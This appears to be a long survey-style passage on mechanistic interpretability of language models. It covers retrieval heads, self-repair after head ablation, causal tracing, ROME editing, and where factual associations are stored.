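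The 46 heads could likewise carry either the instruction to be honest or a verdict on the statement, because an activation from an honest run contains both. A researcher could separate these possibilities by taking the heads' outputs from an honest run on a different statement, one with the opposite truth value, and copying them into the lying run. If the lying model then answered correctly about its own statement, the heads would be carrying the instruction; if it gave the other statement's answer, they would be carrying a verdict.

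### Retrieving an answer from a long text

When the answer is in a document, a model should copy it from the prompt. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that do this when the question and the relevant passage share few words. For example, a long text might mention once that Yuki lives near the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask which character lives in France. A search for heads that output the same token they attend to would miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes "Yuki".

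Their method, LOCOS, scores what a head writes. For each position j, it computes

φ_j = A_j (u · W_O v_j)

where u is the row of the model's final matrix for the correct answer token and the other terms give what the head writes from position j. The result is the head's direct contribution from that position to the answer's logit. LOCOS adds up these contributions over the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch elsewhere. In one of the paper's illustrations, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 contributes nothing to "Yuki", while another with a weight of only 0.08 contributes 1.3.

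Gema and colleagues then disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced each head's query with its average query, so the head could no longer direct its attention based on the question. They scored the answers to 800 new questions with ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer.

| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
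|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Top 5 by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| Top 50 by LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Top 50 by the best earlier method | 0.292 |
| Random sets of up to 50 | 0.358 to 0.402 |

The selection favours heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so removing them might lower the score whatever their role. To check this, Gema and colleagues removed heads that also contribute strongly to the answer, but mainly from outside the relevant passage. Scores stayed close to those with random heads removed. Removing the top 50 selected heads also lowered accuracy on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, from 0.55 to 0.08.

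Meanwhile, the model named the country a city belongs to, answered popular trivia questions and did simple arithmetic about as well as before. This is unusually clear evidence that using information from the prompt and recalling it from the weights can depend on different heads. However, the retrieval texts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long and the memory questions were short, so some of the heads may be necessary for any question that follows a long text. Asking the same trivia questions after a long irrelevant passage would test this. The trivia was also easy, so the removal could have damaged recall somewhat without lowering accuracy much.

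The evidence is stronger for the heads as a group than for any individual head. When Gema and colleagues ranked Qwen3-8B's heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same. Disabling 50 heads lowered the retrieval score to nearly zero in five of six models from three families, and to about 0.1 in the sixth, Qwen3-32B. Removing the heads also made five of the six models worse at finding answers stated literally, so the heads were not dedicated to indirect retrieval.

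### The same facts through different heads

If certain heads stored facts, we might expect them to keep their roles once a model had learned those facts. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed the heads of OLMo-7B through training, testing 40 snapshots and the finished model on 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada. For each predicted token, they traced contributions backwards from the output and selected the heads whose contribution exceeded a threshold, without removing any heads.

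In the first snapshot, 113 of the model's 1,024 heads were active in this sense, and 94 of them contributed to text of all kinds. The finished model had 423 active heads. The number that contributed only to the answers of particular facts grew from 11 to 99, but the group's membership was unstable. The overlap between the group in the last snapshot and the group in the finished model, measured as the shared heads divided by all heads in either group, was only 0.2. Two groups of 99 heads with that overlap would share 33.

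This turnover is less striking given that the last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model had seen about 2.7 trillion. A head near the threshold can also change groups after a small change in its contribution. The model had reached 80% accuracy on facts about both places and people by the 14th snapshot, so it apparently kept giving many of the same answers while the heads involved changed. Hakimi and colleagues found that the MLP layers kept their roles more consistently than the heads did.

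Other training runs show similar shifts. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found about 100 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 during its first two trillion tokens of training, then a sharp rise to between 300 and 449. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) examined existing models as they were trained further on new facts. Heads that move information to the last position increased from almost none, while the share of heads that handle the relation fell.

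Removing the same kind of attention head can have opposite effects in different models, or at different points in one model's training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested prompts in which every example had a different label, so there was no repeated label to copy. The trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 answered 17% of these prompts with one of the labels. Removing 16 heads that normally copy repeated labels raised this share to 73%. In Qwen, removing the same kind of head lowered the share. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the effect reversed during training.

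### Why removing a head can raise accuracy

A head can cause a wrong answer by copying a falsehood, suppressing a truth or supplying a false association of its own. Varying the prompt's content can help separate these cases. The table gives the expected change in accuracy after removing each kind of head, assuming no other component compensates.

| What the head does | Prompt states a falsehood | Prompt states the truth | Prompt states neither |
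|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from the prompt | Rises | Falls or stays the same | Stays the same |
| Suppresses copying | Falls | Rises or stays the same | Stays the same |
| Supplies a false association | Rises or stays the same | Rises or stays the same | Rises |

The false induction heads in GPT-J fit the first row. Removing them greatly improved accuracy with swapped labels and slightly reduced it with correct ones. L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small fit the second row. Removing them reduced the number of factual answers after a false statement, and strengthening them made answers worse after a true one. A test with only false statements would make the copying heads seem to promote falsehood and the suppressing heads seem to promote truth, although both kinds can work without information about which statement is true.

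Only the last column can reveal a head that brings in falsehoods from the model's weights. The question about cracking your knuckles is a suitable test because it doesn't mention arthritis. Suppose an MLP layer retrieves "arthritis" at the position of "knuckles" and a head carries it to the final token position. Removing the head would make the true answer more likely, but the misconception would still be in the MLP's weights, and another head might carry it there when the question is worded differently.

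A head could also store part of an association in its own weights, since its value and output matrices can turn "Paris" into "France". To show that a head stores such a link, a researcher would have to change those matrices and find that the model loses the link across many wordings but keeps its other facts. Higher accuracy after the head's removal doesn't show that the head stored the link, because accuracy would also rise if the head had only carried the falsehood from somewhere else.

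## How other components compensate for a removed head

Removing a head can leave the answer almost unchanged even if the head normally contributes a lot to it. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of "Columbia", and a later head B adds 2.5 if A is removed but nothing otherwise. Removing A then lowers the logit by only 0.5, removing B doesn't change it, and removing both lowers it by 3. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that A matters little and B not at all.

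The direct effect of a head is the change in the answer's logit if the head's own contribution disappeared and every other component kept its original output. The total effect also includes the changes that the removal causes in later components. A has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 0.5. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Researchers usually estimate the direct effect by applying the logit lens to the head's output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes:

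self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. For A, this gives −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5.

A head with a small direct effect can also play a large role. When a prompt asks for the capital of South Carolina, a head that copies information about "South" to the position of "Carolina" writes nothing at the last position, so its direct effect on the answer is zero. Removing it may still change the answer from "Columbia" to "Raleigh".

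### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of self-repair is in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Three heads called name movers help produce the correct name at the last position, and eight others act as backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three name movers reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

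Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This led to a further loss of 0.57 logits, about half of the earlier 1.11-logit rise in the backups' contribution. Other components presumably made up for some of that loss too.

Part of the repair comes from heads that suppress less than before. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to L10H7 and L11H10, the same two heads that lowered the logit of "Google" in Ortu and colleagues' experiments. These heads suppress a name that the model is about to copy, so they suppress less once the name movers are gone.

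McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in factual recall. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and resample-ablated one attention layer at a time at the last position. In one example, ablating layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the model's top word also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

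An earlier hypothesis was that models learn to compensate for removed components through dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary.

McGrath and colleagues measured the model's top word on facts it could complete correctly, but the compensation they describe doesn't seem to depend on that word being correct. If a researcher removed a head that carries "arthritis" in the question about knuckles, other components might restore the misconception in the same way.

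### How much of the loss comes back

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text in several model families, including Pythia and Llama. They used resample ablation and focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so removing it improved the prediction. No fixed correction factor could therefore convert an ablation result into a direct effect. They note that researchers looking for circuits mostly need to know whether a component matters, and that the most important components still tend to stand out. Ablation is more likely to misjudge borderline components.

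Some self-repair is simple arithmetic. Before applying its final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and all remaining contributions grow:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the answer's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′, the ratio of the final LayerNorm scale before ablation to the scale after it, is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution leaves 14.5, and rescaling raises this to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, even though no later head or MLP layer has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected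 tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding S fixed.

Measuring the margin between two answers reduces the problem, because rescaling raises both logits. If the example used a margin of 2 instead of a logit of 15, the first term would be only 0.04 and the margin would fall by 0.47. This may help explain why rescaling matters less in studies that use margins. When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, the documented backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

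Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons. If a head adds 1 to a word's logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

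### Backups or counterweights

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that "backup" components are already working against the signal in the intact model, rather than switching on when another component fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a verdict on pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. One or two MLP neurons in each model accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

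Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal activation, at −1 it has the activation from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between the two. They then measured how much each of 81 later units supported the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of those 68, so their support for the verdict grew as the core signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 units counterweights. They chose the 81 units because the units' output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere in the network.

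Head B in the opening example could be a counterweight with own = 2.5 and γ = −2.5. It would contribute 2.5 at λ = 0 but nothing at λ = 1, where it would look dormant only because two influences on it cancel. Halving A's signal would distinguish a counterweight, which should then contribute 1.25, from a switch, which would stay at zero until the signal fell below some threshold. The lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each unit's response range. This favours a gradual response, although another smooth curve might fit as well.

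The scale also shows how extreme zero ablation can be. Inserting the value v puts a component at

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements and Δ is the opposite statement's activation minus the current one's. Take the earlier example of a head whose output is 5.3 for true statements and 4.7 for false ones. Mean ablation puts it at λ = 0. Zero ablation puts it at −16.7 on a true statement and +16.7 on a false one, far outside the normal range. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses level off beyond −1, so the line can't predict what such an ablation will do.

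Components also oppose one another when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Doubling one layer's output strengthened the next layer's opposition. Removing that output weakened the opposition, and in some cases the next layer then pushed in the direction of the missing output. GPT-2 lacks this pattern between adjacent layers but still has backup heads, so the pattern can't account for all self-repair.

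### Less repair in larger models

Most detailed work on self-repair uses small models, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) tested six Pythia models on the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to cut about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the margin fell. They repeated the removal while holding some of the responding heads at their original outputs.

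| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

After the removal, the margin rose slightly in the smallest model, while in the largest about two thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the smallest model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads normally subtract an amount equal to about 25% of the margin, compared with 5% in the largest.

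Larger models still compensate for a removed head. In the 12B model, holding the selected backup heads at their original outputs increased the loss by 0.30 logits. There were 34 selected heads there and only one in the 1B model, so the larger model's response may be spread more widely and partly cancel out. In the 2.8B model, the loss with both kinds of head held was twice the direct contribution removed, so other components must have made the damage worse.

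McGrath and colleagues found 70% compensation for facts in a 7-billion-parameter model. The result for names suggests that single-head ablations would be less misleading in a model of that size than in GPT-2 small, if facts behaved the same way. The two results don't directly conflict, because McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers and used a different model family. Neither result shows how much compensation to expect when someone removes a single head from Mistral during a factual test.

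### Redundant and inactive heads

Removing a head may also have no effect because another head already does the same job, or because the head is doing nothing on that input. In plain redundancy, unlike self-repair, neither head changes when the other disappears. These invented costs show how the cases differ:

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Remove A, hold B at its original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
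| B compensates for A | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B is inactive | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Removing B alone gives the same result in every row, as does removing both heads, so only the other two columns distinguish the cases. Holding B fixed makes removing A more damaging if B compensates, but has no effect if B is redundant or inactive.

Attention heads are often inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of professional and academic knowledge. For each input, they scored every head by its attention weights, value vectors or output, and used a threshold to decide which heads were inactive and should be zeroed. On average, they could zero 12.18% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The share ranged from under 6% in one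 Qwen2.5 model to over 20% in a version of OLMo-2. Because they chose the heads separately for each input, this doesn't mean that 12% of heads could be permanently removed.

Earlier work had looked for inactive heads by measuring their attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. With that measure, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero only 4.61% of heads. It misses heads that spread their attention over several tokens whose value vectors are all close to zero, and it can wrongly flag heads that attend to the first token but still produce a sizeable output. For most models, the best measure was the head's average output norm divided by the average for its layer. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new measures, because the 12.18% figure uses the best of eleven for each model. In three of the 14 models, attention to the first token did slightly better than any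 of them.

These norms are taken before the output projection, as in NoVo, where many voting heads pick the answer on which their norm is lowest. Such a head may be nearly inactive on true answers and active on false ones. Zeroing it would barely change how the model processes the true answer, but could change the probability of the false ones. A test that removes only heads with small outputs on the current input would miss that effect.

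### Heads with overlapping roles

Labels for heads can mislead when one head fits two descriptions. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads, which copy patterns, with function-vector heads, since either type might let a model learn a task from examples in the prompt. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can add this representation to the model's activations to make it perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

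In each of 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt scored every head as an induction head and as a function-vector head, then took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores were related. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high as a function-vector head.

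Mean-ablating the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than mean-ablating the top induction heads, but both did more damage than removing random heads. The test was then repeated without removing any induction head that was also in the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads remained harmful even when the top induction heads were kept. The apparent importance of induction heads thus depended on a few heads that were also function-vector heads.

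If an experiment spares the heads that have both properties, those heads can compensate for the ones removed, so a small drop could partly reflect self-repair. It would be more informative to separately remove the heads with only the first property, those with only the second, and those with both. Researchers could do the same for the "structural" and "associative" voters in NoVo if they scored every head on both properties instead of giving each a single label.

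The results also depended on the score used. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which earlier work had used to measure learning from context. In most of the larger models, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did.

### Removing heads in groups

To detect compensation, researchers can remove several heads at once and compare the drop in performance with the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. For example, if removing head A lowers performance by 0.5, removing head B by 0, and removing both by 3, the difference is 2.5. Testing pairs could still miss compensation among three heads, because removing any two might do little harm while removing all three does a lot. Testing every group soon becomes impractical, since Mistral's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, about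 178 million groups of three and more than 9 trillion groups of five.

Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a group of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the known group present and once with it absent, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. B's effect would grow from 0 to 2.5. The number of runs increases only in proportion to the number of heads. On GPT-2 small, the ranking separated the eight documented backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 94%, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started from random groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 40%, so the method was finding backups for the name movers in particular.

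The method was less precise elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, its ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average correlation was 0.12. The method also requires knowing the first group of heads. For factual questions, a researcher might start with the voting heads in NoVo that tend to get the same questions wrong, since their votes are partly interchangeable, then remove them and see which other heads become important.

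Removing a group of heads can still leave enough of the model intact to compensate. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small attention-only model to continue number sequences and then corrupted some of the numbers. On average across layers, removing four, six or all eight heads in one layer barely changed the model's accuracy. The residual stream carries information past any single layer, so the model may not need that layer's heads. The average could also hide one layer whose heads do affect accuracy.

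If removing a group of heads lowers accuracy on factual questions more than removing matched random groups does, the model relies on something in that group. The result doesn't identify which heads normally help produce the answer, because the drop can depend on removing both a head and a normally dormant backup. Removing a group that includes both copying and suppressing heads can also have no effect, because their contributions cancel. Removing larger groups makes compensation less likely but general damage more likely, as probably happened when Park and colleagues zeroed the TriviaQA heads.

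## Where factual associations are stored

When a model stops naming Columbia after a component is removed, it may have lost the fact itself, or only the ability to retrieve or output it. Ablation can't distinguish these cases because it replaces activations, while a stored fact is in the weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for activations that restore a lost answer, then rewrote the weights that produce those activations. They concluded that middle MLP layers store facts about a subject. Much later work builds on this conclusion, including the three-step account of recall by Geva and colleagues.

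### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is activation patching in the restoring direction, with random noise in place of a second prompt. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model runs three times:

1. In the clean run, the researcher records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, so the model can no longer tell what the subject is.
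3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back one clean activation at a chosen position and layer. Later layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of that activation is

IE = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer there.

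The residual stream contains the output of all earlier layers, so restoring it doesn't show which of them mattered. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, but restoring a later one still helped recover the answer. The middle MLP layers must therefore add something the answer depends on. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values made no comparable difference.

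These averages hide exceptions. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric".

### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer has two main steps. The first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the residual stream into activations for thousands of units. The second matrix, W, has one column per unit, and the layer's output is the sum

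m = Σ_i k_i v_i

where k_i is the activation of unit i and v_i is its column of W. In the key-value account of MLP storage, k_i measures how well the input matches a pattern, and v_i is what the layer writes when it does. For example, a unit that responds to "South Carolina" might write a vector that raises the score of "Columbia". These keys and values are different from those in attention heads.

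Meng and colleagues use a version of this account in which the key is the whole list of activations, k, and the value is Wk. To replace one value, their editing method, ROME, changes the matrix to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The key k* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. Gradient descent finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else about the subject. The matrix C describes how keys usually overlap, and multiplying by its inverse keeps the edit away from directions that many subjects share. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*.

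Suppose C is the identity matrix and the key for South Carolina is (1, 0). An edit that changes its capital has no effect on a subject with the key (0, 1), but a subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change. A good test of an edit must therefore include similar subjects.

For this purpose, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model, each with paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer still had the higher probability for similar subjects.

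| Edit | Original prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME edits generalized best to paraphrases when made at the subject's last token and around the 18th layer, close to where the effect in causal tracing peaked. Meng and colleagues took this agreement to confirm that these layers store the facts. They also found that edits work in only one direction. Editing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to a prompt for Seattle's iconic landmark.

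### How the method shapes the peak

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the tracing experiment but, instead of adding noise, swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, in 145 pairs of prompts. They restored five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

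Noise may exaggerate the peak by disrupting the model in ways no real prompt would. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. The heads that copy the right name normally give it 58% of their attention. After a swap, they kept this pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the answer fully after a swap, but only about halfway after noise.

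The two methods also remove different information. Noise hides everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a famous building in Europe. Restoring an MLP layer could bring back those general facts and make "Paris" more likely. Swapping in the Colosseum, which is also a famous building in Europe, keeps those general facts, so the restored layers have to supply what distinguishes Paris from Rome. The lower peak may therefore be a better estimate of how much these layers contribute to the particular fact.

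The choice of score affects which token seems to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens had the larger total effect.

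Restoring several layers together also sharpens the peak. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original study, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The restored layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, or they may keep corrupted information from entering between them. The result therefore applies to the whole window. A ten-layer window that Meng and colleagues plot at layer 17 runs from layer 13 to layer 22, about a fifth of the network.

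Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did. Their experiments are compatible with a role for MLP layers at the subject's position but weaken the case for a narrow band of layers.

### Tracing and editing give different answers

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to that fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact with five-layer windows, then used ROME to replace it at each of nine layers, one at a time. Their main measure of success was

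rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98, for example, scores 0.98.

The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (correlation −0.13). Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that methods like ROME usually edit.

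The first comparison is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failures at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also got similar results with paraphrases, similar subjects, another dataset and GPT-2 XL.

They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The goal closest to causal tracing was to make the model give the true answer when noise was added to the subject. Tracing results predicted editing success best for that goal, but they never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance in success for any goal or method.

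An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the original association, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 18 adds 4 to the logit of "Columbia", and an edit makes layer 6 add 10 to the logit of "Greenville". The model now answers "Greenville", although the original association is still in layer 18.

Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing by arguing that it measures where activations carry information about a fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights works best. A mismatch therefore doesn't refute either result. This is reasonable, but it also weakens the original case for storage in middle MLP layers. If the two methods measure different things, a successful edit can't confirm what tracing suggests. Tracing restores activations that may depend on weights elsewhere, and editing can add a new association without changing the old one.

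### Early attention in Qwen models

The evidence so far comes from GPT models. Choe and colleagues argue that early attention layers play a larger role than MLP layers in Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, but their tests gave conflicting results. Restoring the outputs of these attention layers at the subject's last token had a large effect. They then restored the residual stream and corrupted only the attention or MLP layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect this removed, averaged over 100 facts per model.

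| Model | Attention corrupted (%) | MLP corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

Choe and colleagues argue that this test underestimates attention, because information can reach its destination by other paths. In a third test, they zeroed the output of five consecutive attention or MLP layers at the subject's last token and measured what share of the model's top 50 words for the subject were related to it. Zeroing early attention layers substantially lowered this share in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, so they conclude that those layers store many of the associations.

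A simpler explanation for all three results is that early attention may assemble the subject's name, by carrying information from "South" to "Carolina", while MLP layers retrieve the facts. Restoring attention would then help because it gives the MLP layers an uncorrupted name. Corrupting attention after the name is assembled would do little harm, but zeroing it from the start would prevent the model from recognizing the subject.

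The difference between model families isn't clear-cut either. Zeroing early attention also caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen were inconsistent.

### An MLP that selects facts without storing them

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can need its MLP to recall every fact even though the MLP stores none of them. The paper's task has N subjects and R relations, and each subject-relation pair has one answer. An MLP that works as a lookup table needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to N × R.

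In this construction, the subject's embedding contains the answers. The embedding for South Carolina might have one block of numbers for its capital, Columbia, and another for its country, the United States. Attention brings the subject and the relation together at one position. When the relation is "capital", the MLP keeps the capital block and suppresses the others. A second version has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation to select the answer.

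The embedding needs a width proportional to R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The total number of parameters is similar to a lookup table's, but most of them are now in the embedding table.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With trainable embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorize all the facts for up to 16 relations. With frozen random embeddings, 16 relations required 512 dimensions.

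Next, they froze a trained MLP and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They calculated new subject embeddings to encode these facts, and without further training the network answered a substantial share correctly. An MLP that had only memorized the old facts could not have done this, so this one must have learned a general way to select an answer.

Networks that were too small also made the kind of errors expected under this account. With 16 relations, 78% to 84% of their errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as the country instead of the capital.

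The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the answer's output vector from the residual stream at the subject's last token. They scored each prediction by the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, so first place scores 1 and second place scores 0.5. For facts about people, the average score over five models was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer.

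They describe this evidence as correlational. "South Carolina" is also at least two tokens in most models, so it has no single embedding that could store its capital. Earlier layers would have to build a representation that contains "Columbia" from an association stored in their weights. Full-sized models could therefore combine both mechanisms, with early MLP layers storing the facts and later layers selecting among them.

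### Signals that accompany recall

To answer a factual question, a model must also identify which relation the prompt asks about. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) tried to identify the relation between two names in a sentence from the model's attention output just before it wrote the second name. They split this output into each head's contribution and trained linear probes on selected values from these contributions. With five possible relations and five examples of each, the probes were right about 90% of the time in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, their accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 86.8% for probes trained on the combined attention output and 64.6% for probes that used only the heads' contributions from the last token of the first name.

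Some of the advantage over the combined output may come from having many more numbers to choose from. The prompt also contained the full sentence with blanks for the names, so the probe could succeed without any stored fact. In a harder test with 16 relations, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" but only 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber can trace each prediction back to heads and words, but they stress that this explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

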